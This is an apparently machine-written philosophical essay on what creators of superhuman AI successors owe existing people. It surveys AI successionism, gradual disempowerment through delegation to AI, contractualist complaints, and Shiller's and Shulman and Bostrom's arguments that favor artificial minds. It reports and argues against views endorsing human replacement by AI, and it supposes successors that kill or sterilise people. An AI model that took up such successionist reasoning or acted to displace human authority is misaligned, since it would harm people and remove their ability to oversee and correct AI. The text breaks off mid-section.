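# Obligations to humans when creating more capable AI successors

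## What is a successor system, and what is at issue for people now alive?

A successor system is an AI system more capable than humans across most domains, which could take over roles, resources or authority that humans now hold. Building one raises questions about the system itself, such as whether anyone may own it or switch it off. It also raises the question of what its creators owe existing humans, meaning the individual people alive when someone decides to create the system. These people would have to live with the result, and most of them would have no part in the decision.

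The work of AI laboratories has made this a practical matter. Ruxandra Teslo reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that people in San Francisco talk of self-improving AI, where each generation of systems builds the next, as perhaps a few months away. An employee of one large laboratory told her he could see no future after superintelligence except rule by a machine, which with luck would be benevolent. Zvi Mowshowitz believes, as he writes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), that most AI companies know how unwelcome such a handover would be but have no better plan.

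### Where the idea of an artificial heir comes from

The usual starting point is *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), by Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec argued that the ancestors of modern humans passed on almost everything through their genes, but later generations relied more and more on culture, the information kept in brains, libraries and computers. People still had to maintain that information, he wrote, but machines did a larger share of the work each year. Once machines could repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture would be able to continue without humans. Moravec described the human race in that future as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he did not mean this as a warning, because he thought people could join the machines by copying their minds into computers. Leithauser (1989), who reviewed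 the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, enjoyed it but thought it paid too little attention to the darker moral side.

Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) uses the term AI successionists for people today who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and who would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct as a result. She traces the view through Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to stop digital minds from taking over. She also traces it through effective accelerationism, a movement from 2022 whose founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants advanced AI as fast as possible. The view has academic supporters too. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs literally count as human descendants under Darwinian theory, and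 the computer scientist Richard Sutton compares AIs with children, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

The most active organiser is Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm and promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we ought to want it to replace us. Samuel attended his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, along with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. One laboratory researcher told her that he would find human extinction acceptable because AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

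It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Samuel calls it highly influential, but her evidence is a symposium's guest list and some remarks by well-known investors, and people can attend a symposium without agreeing with its host. Some guests preferred to merge with machines, and one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, told the room he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella himself told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

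Samuel, a critic, replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans whatever a cosmic observer might prefer. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous but want to think well of themselves, and that a doctrine that makes humanity's replacement heroic or inevitable eases that tension. This may well explain why the doctrine spreads, but, as Kulveit grants, it has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true. One commenter pointed out that somebody could write much the same post about the AI safety movement.

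Writers also disagree about how widely the label "successionism" should apply. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, finds it too narrow because many technologists reject a separate AI successor but would still like posthumans, meaning transformed versions of themselves, to replace the biological species. Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, thinks that critics apply it too widely. He condemns "true successionism", the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests, but finds "handoverism" plausible. On that view, humans put their own interests first and conclude that well-designed AIs in control would serve those interests best.

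The heads of two AI laboratories have rejected the ideas of handing governance to AI and replacing people with it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called turning governance over to AI "a bad idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has said his company wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them", though The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* pairs this with a 2017 blog post in which he expected humans to be the first species to design their own descendants.

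### Capability, welfare, moral status and authority

In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes Faggella's definition of a worthy successor as a being that surpasses the whole human race in capability, intelligence, chances of survival "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" seems to imply that moral value follows from the other qualities. It doesn't obviously follow from intelligence or the ability to survive, and anyone who thinks it does needs to explain why.

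People often conflate four distinct properties. Capability is what a system can do. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being, so a system has welfare only if things can go well or badly for it. Moral status is mattering morally for one's own sake. Political authority is the power to make decisions that bind others, which a system might hold with or without a right to it.

A system could have the first of these and none of the rest. A program that out-designs every engineer on Earth might have no experiences and no interests, in which case nobody could benefit it or injure it. Alexander imagines an AI candidate for the American presidency that is wiser and more honest than its human rivals and has "no wants of its own". If it won, it would have capability and authority, and perhaps no welfare at all. (Perhaps, because Alexander also gives it a desire to serve. On a theory that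 equates welfare with getting what one desires, that one desire might be enough.)

People have long inferred welfare from capability, and Leithauser caught Moravec doing it. Moravec proposed giving robots two kinds of internal message: one reports success and makes the current activity more likely to continue, while the other reports danger and tends to interrupt it. He called them "pleasure" and "pain", at first in quotation marks, then dropped the marks and wrote as though the robots felt something. Whether a signal that interrupts an activity also hurts is a separate question, and a machine could become very capable without anybody answering it.

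Moral status does not depend on capability, welfare or good behavior either, at least among humans. A newborn can do almost nothing and a patient in constant pain has very low welfare, yet on the ordinary view both matter as much as anyone else. The successionist claim that AIs could become our "moral superiors" could mean either that they would behave better than we do or that they would matter more. A saint behaves better than most people, but few would conclude that a doctor should treat the saint's broken leg first.

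Authority is a separate issue. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture at Harvard in autumn 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said that he keeps his standing as a citizen even if his neighbour has better judgment, and that he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. Amodei similarly distinguishes an AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from one that runs the world. The distinction is sound, but it may be harder to maintain in practice, because people tend to defer to whoever is usually right.

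### Coexistence, displacement and replacement

Three outcomes need separate names, since the objections that people could raise differ from one to the next.

In coexistence with shared gains, humans live alongside successor systems, benefit from them and keep their authority. In displacement, humans survive but with less wealth or less authority than before. In replacement, no humans remain, because they have died out or been killed. Other writers use "replacement" for something much milder. The "replacement doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, is a forecast about jobs, that AI will take over many or most human tasks.

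AI systems could displace people without being hostile to them. Ball asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than people could. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners hand control to the AI systems, and competitors have to do the same. Over time the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, even though each decision to delegate made sense to the person who made it.

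Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to define more precisely what people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption can cause humans to lose control even if no AI gains it. The paper's survey of earlier work includes a paper by Kulveit and co-authors on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences. It also includes a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes domination (AI systems exercise power over people), incapacitation (they undermine people's power to get what they want) and disenfranchisement (they play the key role in settling humanity's future). People could be disenfranchised in this sense and still live very comfortably.

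That possibility is why the definition of displacement reads "wealth or authority". Ball compares humans under benevolent machine rule to passengers in a very nice car, with no say in where it goes. Humans would be in the same position under Alexander's handover, but he does not think they would lose much, since he regards the state as a service provider and is happy to automate service providers. Ball's whole objection is that humans would lose control, however well they were treated. So the two could agree on every forecast about human welfare and still disagree about whether to allow the handover.

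Replacement also covers very different cases. Faggella expects humanity to "fade out" and hopes this will happen in a nice way. The species could end because people had fewer and fewer children, and everyone now alive might still live a full and pleasant life. It could also end in a massacre, which would cut those lives short.

### Harming people, wronging people, and losing the species

To harm someone is to make them worse off than they are in a stated baseline, the situation used for comparison. To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to them, whether or not the outcome is worse overall. Harm and wrong often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from an existing bakery harms its owner by reducing his income, but does not wrong him. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient after she has refused wrongs her, even if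 the operation saves her life.

Whether someone has suffered harm depends on the baseline for comparison. A translator who loses her job to an AI system and receives a pension of twice her old salary has more money than before. She may still have less than she would have had if nobody had built the system and her career had flourished, and much less than an equal share of what the system earns. A claim that successor systems would or would not harm people is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies the baseline.

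Much of the present dispute is about wrongs that people could suffer even if they were not harmed. Amodei, arguing against government by AI, writes that defenders of autocracy have always promised better decisions, and that even if they were right, which he doubts, nobody should trade away self-determination for efficiency. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a similar point against him, that no one voted to build such systems. Each argument could support a complaint, in the sense of an objection that a particular person can raise on their own behalf, without having to show any financial loss.

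Duties to living individuals also differ from concern for the human species. In Moravec's future, as Leithauser observed, the individual would become deathless while the species vanished. If copying a mind into a computer preserves the person, which is highly uncertain, every human now alive could survive the end of humanity. Something descended from humanity could also continue without most of the people now living. A biologist at Faggella's symposium, for example, told Samuel that AI should direct the merger of humans with machines and that only a select group of people would make it through.

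Appeals to "humanity" often mix concern for the human story as a whole with concern for individual people. Ball defends human primacy partly because people are stewards of a civilisation that their ancestors built, and partly because each person has a right to walk their own path. Stewardship might still be a reason to care about the human story if everyone now alive were content to see it end, whereas the right to one's own path belongs to individuals, any of whom could complain if somebody took that right away.

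### An invented example with five options

Suppose a society of 100 humans can create 1,000 successor systems or none. If it creates them, the two groups could live together on any of four sets of terms. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not forecasts.

| Option | Humans | Welfare of each human | Successors | Welfare of each successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 10 | 0 | – |
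| S | 100 | 12 | 1,000 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 40 | 1,000 | 60 |
| D | 100 | 6 | 1,000 | 200 |
| P | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 2 |

In N, nobody creates successors and the humans stay as they are, so the present and the future without successors give the same baseline. In real life, the two would differ. The 100 humans are the same individuals in every row. A positive number means a life worth living, and zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

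The example assumes, in the successors' favor, that they have welfare and that it can be measured on the same scale as a human's, although nobody yet knows how to do that for a machine. It also assumes that every member of a group has the same welfare, which has never been true of an actual society.

D is a case of displacement, since the humans survive with less than they had. S, F and P are cases of coexistence with shared gains provided that the humans also keep their authority, which the welfare numbers don't measure. For instance, F could describe a self-governing human society with rich neighbours, or 100 well-kept people whom the successors govern. None of the five options is a case of replacement, because the humans survive in all of them.

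## On what grounds could existing people say they were wronged?

Existing people could object to successor systems on at least four grounds: that someone killed them or left them to die out, that they lost income or a fair share of resources, that they came under an authority they could not contest, or that they lost their standing or purpose. Each of these complaints is hardest to defend in a world where nobody violates anyone's rights and every human is materially better off. Option S in the invented example comes close, since every human rises from 10 to 12. Whether those humans have a complaint depends partly on the baseline for comparison.

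### Worse off than what?

The usual baselines are a person's past, what she would otherwise have had, and what she had a right to. Suppose the creators choose S, so that each human's life is at 12 whichever baseline we use. Compared with the past, when they were at 10, each human has gained 2. If ordinary medicine and economic growth would have raised everyone to 15 without any successors, each has lost 3 compared with that future. If the successors also run on land and power plants that the 100 humans own in common, and a fair rent would have brought each human to 20, each has 8 less than they had a right to.

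Each baseline has a weakness. If a thief robs a woman on the day her salary doubles, she may still be richer than she was the day before, so a comparison with the past shows no harm. A comparison with how she would have fared otherwise does show harm, but the same test also implies that a baker harms a rival by opening a better shop across the road, and that anyone who could have given the woman a present and didn't has harmed her. A comparison with what people are entitled to gives the right answer in these cases, but only if we already know what they are entitled to, and that is usually what is in dispute.

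Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, defends comparing how a person fares with how that same person could have fared. In one of his cases, an adoptive parent will have a daughter, Beth, whatever happens. The parent can either make sure that Beth lives to 70, or let a syndrome kill her at 50 and also have a second child, Ann, who would live to 71 and would otherwise never exist. Having both children produces 121 years of happy life, and having only Beth produces 70. Otsuka still thinks the parent should choose Beth's longer life, because Beth would lose twenty years for Ann's sake, whereas Ann loses nothing by never existing.

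The choice between D and N has the same structure. Like Beth, the humans exist either way, and in D their welfare falls from 10 to 6 so that others can come into existence. On Otsuka's view, they have a real complaint. But he also gives weight to how good the outcome is overall, so he doesn't think complaints are always decisive. Total welfare in D is about 200 times that in N, and whether this could outweigh the complaint is a question about aggregate welfare.

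### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives individual complaints the central role in ethics. On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for regulating behavior that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, highlight two restrictions that Scanlon places on the reasons for rejecting a principle. First, impersonal values don't count by themselves, so nobody can reject a principle merely because the universe would contain less beauty or happiness. Second, only the reasons of individuals count, so many small complaints can't be added up to outweigh one large one.

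A contractualist compares the strongest objection that any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection that any one person has to the alternatives. The 1,000 successors in the example therefore gain no advantage over the 100 humans from their numbers. A contractualist also assesses principles for everyone to live by, and so asks what would happen if people in general felt free to act in a certain way. This is important when no particular person seems to have done anything wrong.

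### Income and a fair share

The most familiar complaint comes from a worker whose job disappears. If she is richer than before, she can't complain that she is worse off than she was. She may well be worse off than if her career had continued, but that alone doesn't show she was wronged. A baker who loses customers to a new bakery is also worse off than he would have been, and he isn't wronged, because he had no claim to their business. Her complaint has to be that she received less than she was owed.

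She may still have that complaint if people have respected only her legal rights. The law might have allowed the builders of successor systems to take things she had a moral stake in, such as the writing the systems learned from or the natural resources they run on, without paying for them. If people have respected her moral rights too, she has everything she could claim, and the complaint fails by definition. Anyone who says that enriched people have nothing to complain about therefore needs to specify which rights they mean.

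The humans in S could also object that the creators might have chosen F, which would have given them 40 each instead of 12. This complaint is stronger than the worker's, but if the same successors would exist in both options, they could object to F, where each would have 60 instead of 100. Otsuka discusses a similar difficulty, in which the only way to satisfy one person's complaint gives someone else a complaint that is nearly as strong, and he thinks the first complaint need not decide the matter. Here each successor would lose 40 so that each human could gain 28, so the successors would have the better objection if only the size of a loss mattered. But Scanlon allows being badly off in absolute terms to count in a person's favor, and a human at 12 is much worse off than a successor at 60.

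### An authority nobody can contest

Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2008) imagines a case in which humans lose their authority but almost nothing else. Benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that they do need to run these societies themselves and that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their culture. Nobody need be in pain or poorer, but Williams expected some humans to resist and others to collaborate.

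A comparison with animals elsewhere in his essay helps explain what the resisters would be resisting. Animals cannot ask for justifications or understand them, so the only moral question for humans about animals is how to treat them. Humans can answer back, and oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves. If nobody could contest an authority, the people under it could still speak, but it would make no difference, and their rulers would only have to decide how to treat them. Better treatment would not answer their complaint, which is about who decides.

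People could reasonably object to permanently losing their collective power to remove a government, which is different from taking instructions from something cleverer than they are. Most people already live under institutions they cannot personally overrule, such as central banks, and one vote almost never decides an election, but voters together can remove the government that appoints the central bankers. If humans could dismiss an AI administration as easily as they now dismiss a government, they would have much less to complain about.

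Some people, perhaps including Scott Alexander, would not mind even a permanent loss, but that would not answer the complaint of someone else who wanted a say.

Humans could also lose their influence without any takeover, as in Dean Ball's example of companies that hand control to AI systems to keep up with competitors. Suppose each such transfer is a lawful contract between willing parties and the profits make everyone richer. Nobody has broken a promise, stolen anything or intended for humans to lose influence. Even if every step was permissible, it may not follow that nobody was wronged.

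A contractualist doesn't have to accept that inference. A principle that lets anyone irreversibly delegate any decision to machines could eventually leave everyone without a say, including children and others who never signed a contract. They could object to the principle even if no single contract did noticeable damage. Other people would object to a ban on delegation, since a company that could not automate its management might go bankrupt and patients might wait longer for a new drug. The patients' objection is serious, but it has much less force against a requirement that people be able to reverse the delegation. So the complaint about gradual loss of influence seems to survive the test, at least where the loss is permanent. It is less clear who would have the duty to prevent that loss, because one company acting alone could change very little.

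### Standing and purpose

Loss of purpose is the weakest of the four complaints on its own. A mathematician who has spent twenty years on a problem will be disappointed if a machine solves it first. She would be just as disappointed if a human rival did, and the rival would not have wronged her. A superior player does not always ruin a game, either. People still play chess, although programs have been better than the world champion for decades.

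A mathematician who is outdone can usually find something else useful to do, but people surrounded by successor systems that did everything better might not be able to. A contractualist can count that as a real burden, which money might not relieve. But the burdens of people whom the same systems could cure of fatal diseases would probably outweigh it. The creators might at most owe people an attempt to preserve some work that matters.

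Standing could mean either of two things. If it means being someone to whom others must justify what they do, then losing it is part of living under an authority that one cannot contest, and the same objection applies. If it means being the cleverest kind of creature on Earth, nobody has a claim to it, just as the tallest child in a class has no claim that a taller one stay away. (Whether beings with higher moral status could lower the status of ordinary people is a separate question, which the comparison with posthumans raises.)

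### Death and dying out

The test does not help much with cases of killing. Nobody can stipulate that a killer respected the victim's rights unless the victim consented, and wealth cannot compensate the dead. The difficult case is one where humanity dies out even though nobody has killed anyone.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used Scanlon's theory to consider four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong. It would prevent a great many people from being born. It would end the only known intelligent life, along with its culture and knowledge. It would cause existing people pain or early death. And it would cause them psychological harm, such as despair or a feeling that their projects no longer had a point.

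She accepts only physical suffering, early death and psychological harm as grounds for complaint, because existing people would bear them. In her view, someone who never exists has no interests to neglect. The loss of intelligent life is impersonal, so it counts only to the extent that it is bad for particular people.

Everyone in a generation might freely decide not to have children, perhaps because they find AI companions or other pursuits more absorbing. If they lived to ninety in great comfort and didn't mind being the last, neither of the reasons that Finneron-Burns admits would apply to them, so on that view nobody would have wronged anybody. This is roughly the outcome Dan Faggella hopes for when he says that humanity could "fade out". A contractualist of this kind could doubt that it would go so smoothly but would have no objection if it did.

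Under the same theory, forced replacement is wrong even if it is painless. A successor system that killed people in their sleep would take away years they had reason to want. One that secretly sterilised them would take away their chance of having children, which is a loss to existing people even if they never find out. Forced and unforced replacement are therefore morally very different under this theory, even though both might lead to the same world a century later, with successors everywhere and no humans.

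Any real decline would probably fall in between. If nine people in ten stopped having children, the tenth might grow old in an emptying world that he never chose. He could not complain that his neighbours had wronged him, because they did not owe it to him to have children. But if a company had deliberately designed its AI companions to make family life less attractive, the neighbours might have a complaint against the company, and calling the decline voluntary would be misleading.

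### Can those who never exist complain?

Otsuka agrees with Finneron-Burns that people who are never born have no complaint. He argues that a merely possible person is only the absence of a person, so there is no one with standing to complain. Most views that rely on individual complaints would imply the same about successor systems that nobody builds. The humans who would have only 6 under D have an objection to it, but nobody has an objection to N, because the 1,000 successors who would have had lives at 200 never exist if the creators choose N.

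The philosopher Johann Frick links this to the common belief that we have a strong reason not to create a child whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create a child just because her life would be happy. Applied to AI successors, this belief implies that creators must not build systems whose lives would be bad for them, but need not build any whose lives would be good.

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualists can give possible people more weight than this. They reject treating never existing as equal to having a life with zero welfare, because everyone who was never born would then have suffered a loss. Almost any policy affects who is born later, so someone could always object to it, and hardly any principle would survive.

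Instead they follow an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. Someone with a good life would be glad to have it, so she has an interest in the outcome where she lives. Choosing the other outcome ignores that interest, even though it leaves nobody worse off. On this view, Finneron-Burns mistakenly counted only burdens as interests and overlooked benefits.

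Finneron-Burns also argues that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a person whose life was nothing but suffering could surely complain about being created. They think that what matters to her is how her life goes, and that the same should be true for someone with a good life.

The two cases are less alike than this suggests. The suffering person exists and has to put up with her life, but the happy person whom nobody created doesn't exist, so counting her objection means counting an objection from a world that never came about. Otsuka and Finneron-Burns refuse to do this, and I can't see how the example of the suffering person would change their minds. Beard and Kaczmarek more or less accept this, concluding that a contractualist can legitimately deny that possible people have claims but doesn't have to.

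Beard and Kaczmarek's position would also be awkward to use only in defense of humanity. They are writing about future humans, but a successor's life could be good for the successor in the same sense. If unborn humans have a claim to exist, so do unbuilt successors that would enjoy their lives. Beard and Kaczmarek do suggest that existing people's claims to be better off could take priority over any possible person's claim to exist, even when the benefit of existing is huge. That would protect people now alive from being made worse off for the sake of successors, but it would give their unborn grandchildren no advantage over unbuilt successors.

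Frick objects to extinction on a different ground, that humanity as a whole has value for its own sake. This objection could apply even if humanity died out because everyone chose not to have children. But it requires him to give up Scanlon's ban on impersonal values, and a supporter of succession will ask why humanity should have this value if its successors do not.

### Is it a prejudice to side with humans?

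Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism, a word that the philosopher Peter Singer had made popular. *Science and Speciesism* gives Singer's definition as a prejudice or bias in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The accusation is that people who prefer humans to equally deserving machines make the same mistake as people who prefer their own race.

Williams denied this. He argued that people who put humans first only have to think that humans matter more to humans. They do not have to think that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He also distinguished this preference from racism. Racists who were asked to justify themselves claimed that their victims were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false. But people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building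 send help for that reason alone, without any theory about the occupants' abilities.

Critics of speciesism usually want to replace "human" with mental capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams asked why those should matter. If they matter because people value them, people also value being human. If they matter because a universe with more of them is better, critics are assuming that the universe has a point of view. Faggella's case for a worthy successor, which ranks beings by their capabilities, seems open to the same question.

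The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* offer a good reply to this. Someone who thinks that humans do not matter more than other beings can also speak from a human point of view, and doesn't need the universe's support any more than Williams does. The notes also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, given that loyalty to one's race is a group loyalty too. Williams knew that people could argue about this. He showed that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea, but showing that it is a good one takes a further argument.

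Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford. Savulescu thinks that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. If people discovered that half of humanity was made of silicon, they probably wouldn't mind much, and Savulescu takes this to show that species doesn't matter. Grau answers that "human" in ordinary moral talk means the kind of creature that people recognise as one of themselves, not a genetic category, so the silicon half would still count.

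This is a reasonable answer, but it makes it harder to exclude AI from humanity. If creatures made of silicon can be human, perhaps an AI system that learned everything it knows from human writing can be too. A researcher at Faggella's symposium made a similar point. Defenders of Williams would presumably reply that the silicon people had grown up and lived among everyone else, whereas the AI system had only read about human life.

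Williams ended his story about the aliens with the question "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) repeats. Grau quotes Singer as answering that he would be on the side that does what is right. Singer thinks that people should overcome their tribal instincts and accept the removal of humanity if a fair and well-informed judge found that it was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether the resisters could have a moral justification.

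Under contractualism, existing people have a ground for complaint that doesn't depend on their species. They can object to a principle that would allow anyone to kill them or rule them without giving them a say, and an alien in their position could make the same objection. The complaints about income don't depend on species either. Partiality to humans is much more important for people who object to a gentle extinction, in which humanity ends but no existing person loses anything else.

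Nina Panickssery objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, though she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She would not want anyone to kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She accepts gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses it. If extinction were nearly certain, she would rather leave an AI successor than nothing.

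A preference is not justified just because it is natural. People also seem to have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and most try to suppress it. Panickssery could reply that people generally approve of their love for their families when they think about it, but not of their urge to hurt opponents. The comparison with families also has limits, since a mother may feed her own child first but may not poison somebody else's. Similarly, partiality might allow people to refuse to build successors or make way for them, but not to mistreat successors that already existed and could suffer.

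Panickssery's example is persuasive partly because killing and sterilising people is wrong anyway. Without those acts, someone who wants humanity to continue would be objecting to other people's decision not to have children, and their right to make that decision is surely stronger than her wish for the species to survive. She would have a better case against a company that set out to build humanity's replacement, because the company's directors have no comparable personal stake in being allowed to do it.

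## Can the good of the successors outweigh the claims of humans?

Many philosophers think that contractualism leaves out something important because it does not add up the claims of individuals. If a great many successor systems could have extremely good lives, a world with them might be so much better than one without them that existing humans' objections would matter very little in comparison.

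### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues from five premises that humans should eventually arrange their own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
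3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial creatures will turn them into good lives more efficiently than humans do.
4. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

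To limit the harm to humans, Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial progeny instead of children, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He would not stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether humans would do anything wrong by continuing the species. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing".

Shiller's defense of the Future Beneficence Principle starts from climate change. Burning more coal affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the heat in a century may exist only because we burned it. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin their climate for our own profit. The reason can't be that particular people end up worse off than they would have been, so he thinks it must be that future lives go less well overall. If that is a reason to avoid the worse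 future, it should also be a reason to choose the better one. He adds that almost every long-term policy has some bad effects, so hardly any would be permissible if good effects didn't count.

A critic could accept the verdict about coal without accepting the principle. Perhaps we owe a decent life to whoever comes to exist. That duty would forbid us to leave people a ruined planet, but it would not require us to produce the best lives possible.

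Some opponents of replacement deny that machines could be conscious, or that anyone could know if they were. Shiller finds this position reasonable but precarious, because new findings about minds could refute their whole case. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland.

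Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Michael Otsuka, who think that those who never exist have no complaint, would reject the Future Beneficence Principle as it applies here. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls Finneron-Burns's position an equivalence view, on which extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. On what Torres calls a further-loss view, the absence of humanity would be an additional evil. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, for example, described a universal refusal to have children as "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if the evil is the loss of future happiness, happy successors would make up for it, so a utilitarian of this kind might have a weaker objection to replacement than someone who holds the equivalence view.

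Bernard Williams and Nina Panickssery would presumably deny that successors could replace what humans value in one another. Shiller thinks machines could reproduce everything about humans except their natural origin, and he sees no reason to care so much about that. This is a weak reply to Panickssery, because a woman who refuses to exchange her family for a happier one isn't thinking about how natural her family is.

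The premise that the cost to "ourselves" would be low is also doubtful, because a loss that is small on average across a group can be very large for someone who badly wants grandchildren. Shiller would allow her to have children anyway, but if enough people did so, humanity wouldn't die out. His argument is therefore strongest where nearly everyone already agrees with him, and it gives nobody a reason to override those who don't.

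### From Nozick's monster to a forecast

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should always bring about the most total welfare. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If a sandwich would give a hungry man 10 units of welfare and the monster 1,000, a utilitarian has to give it to the monster. By the same reasoning, the utilitarian has to give the monster the man's house and eventually sacrifice the man himself. Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of extra lives, whose combined welfare could have a similar effect.

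Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could one day build such creatures, which they call super-beneficiaries. A super-beneficiary is far more efficient than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. The paper lists nine ways digital minds might qualify, some of which matter only under particular theories of well-being. Five of the nine illustrate the argument.

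Copying could turn a few digital minds into billions within a human lifetime, if someone paid for the hardware. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that being numerous is different from being efficient. A country of a billion people needs more grain than a country of a million, but each person gets no more enjoyment from a loaf of bread.

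Digital minds would need no food or housing, and their hardware would probably keep getting cheaper. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that would be a strong argument for favoring them when energy is scarce. The Forum post objects that Shulman and Bostrom give very little evidence about the actual costs of running digital minds.

Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think that how much life a mind has should be measured by the time it experiences. By that measure, even a single digital mind would have a great deal to gain from extra money, which it could use to run faster and fit more life into each year.

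**More pleasure.** There is an evolutionary reason for pain to be stronger than pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance, or the boredom that makes pleasures fade, and they might produce pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel. The Forum post expresses doubt that anyone can compare the intensity of pleasures in different minds. It adds that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it.

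**Easily met preferences.** If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and satisfying it would take almost no resources. Many philosophers would not count satisfying such a pointless wish as welfare, but designers could also give digital minds more ordinary wishes, such as for friendship and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

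Shulman and Bostrom think that non-utilitarians face this problem too. Even a state that violates nobody's rights has to decide who gets public money. Suppose it has enough to pay ten million humans a basic income of $10,000 each, and then ten billion digital minds with equal moral status become citizens. An equal payment would be about $10. The digital minds would also have nearly all the votes. And if the state let humans reproduce as they liked, it would need a reason not to let digital minds do the same.

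The same Forum post replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people regard this as discrimination against everyone else. That is a good answer to the $10 payment, but a state with a fixed budget could still keep many more digital minds alive than humans with the same money. The problem would be much smaller if the state limited how fast digital minds could copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes, they would accept such limits on themselves.

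If morality concerns only people who already exist, super-beneficiaries have no claims before they are created but gain them once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that this is a reason not to create them.

### Replacing humans one at a time

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, wants to resist replacement while granting utilitarians two large assumptions, that only welfare has value and that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. He first shows how difficult this is. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten successors, each with 100 times the human's welfare. His principle of Beneficent Replacement implies that replacing one human with ten such successors always makes the population better.

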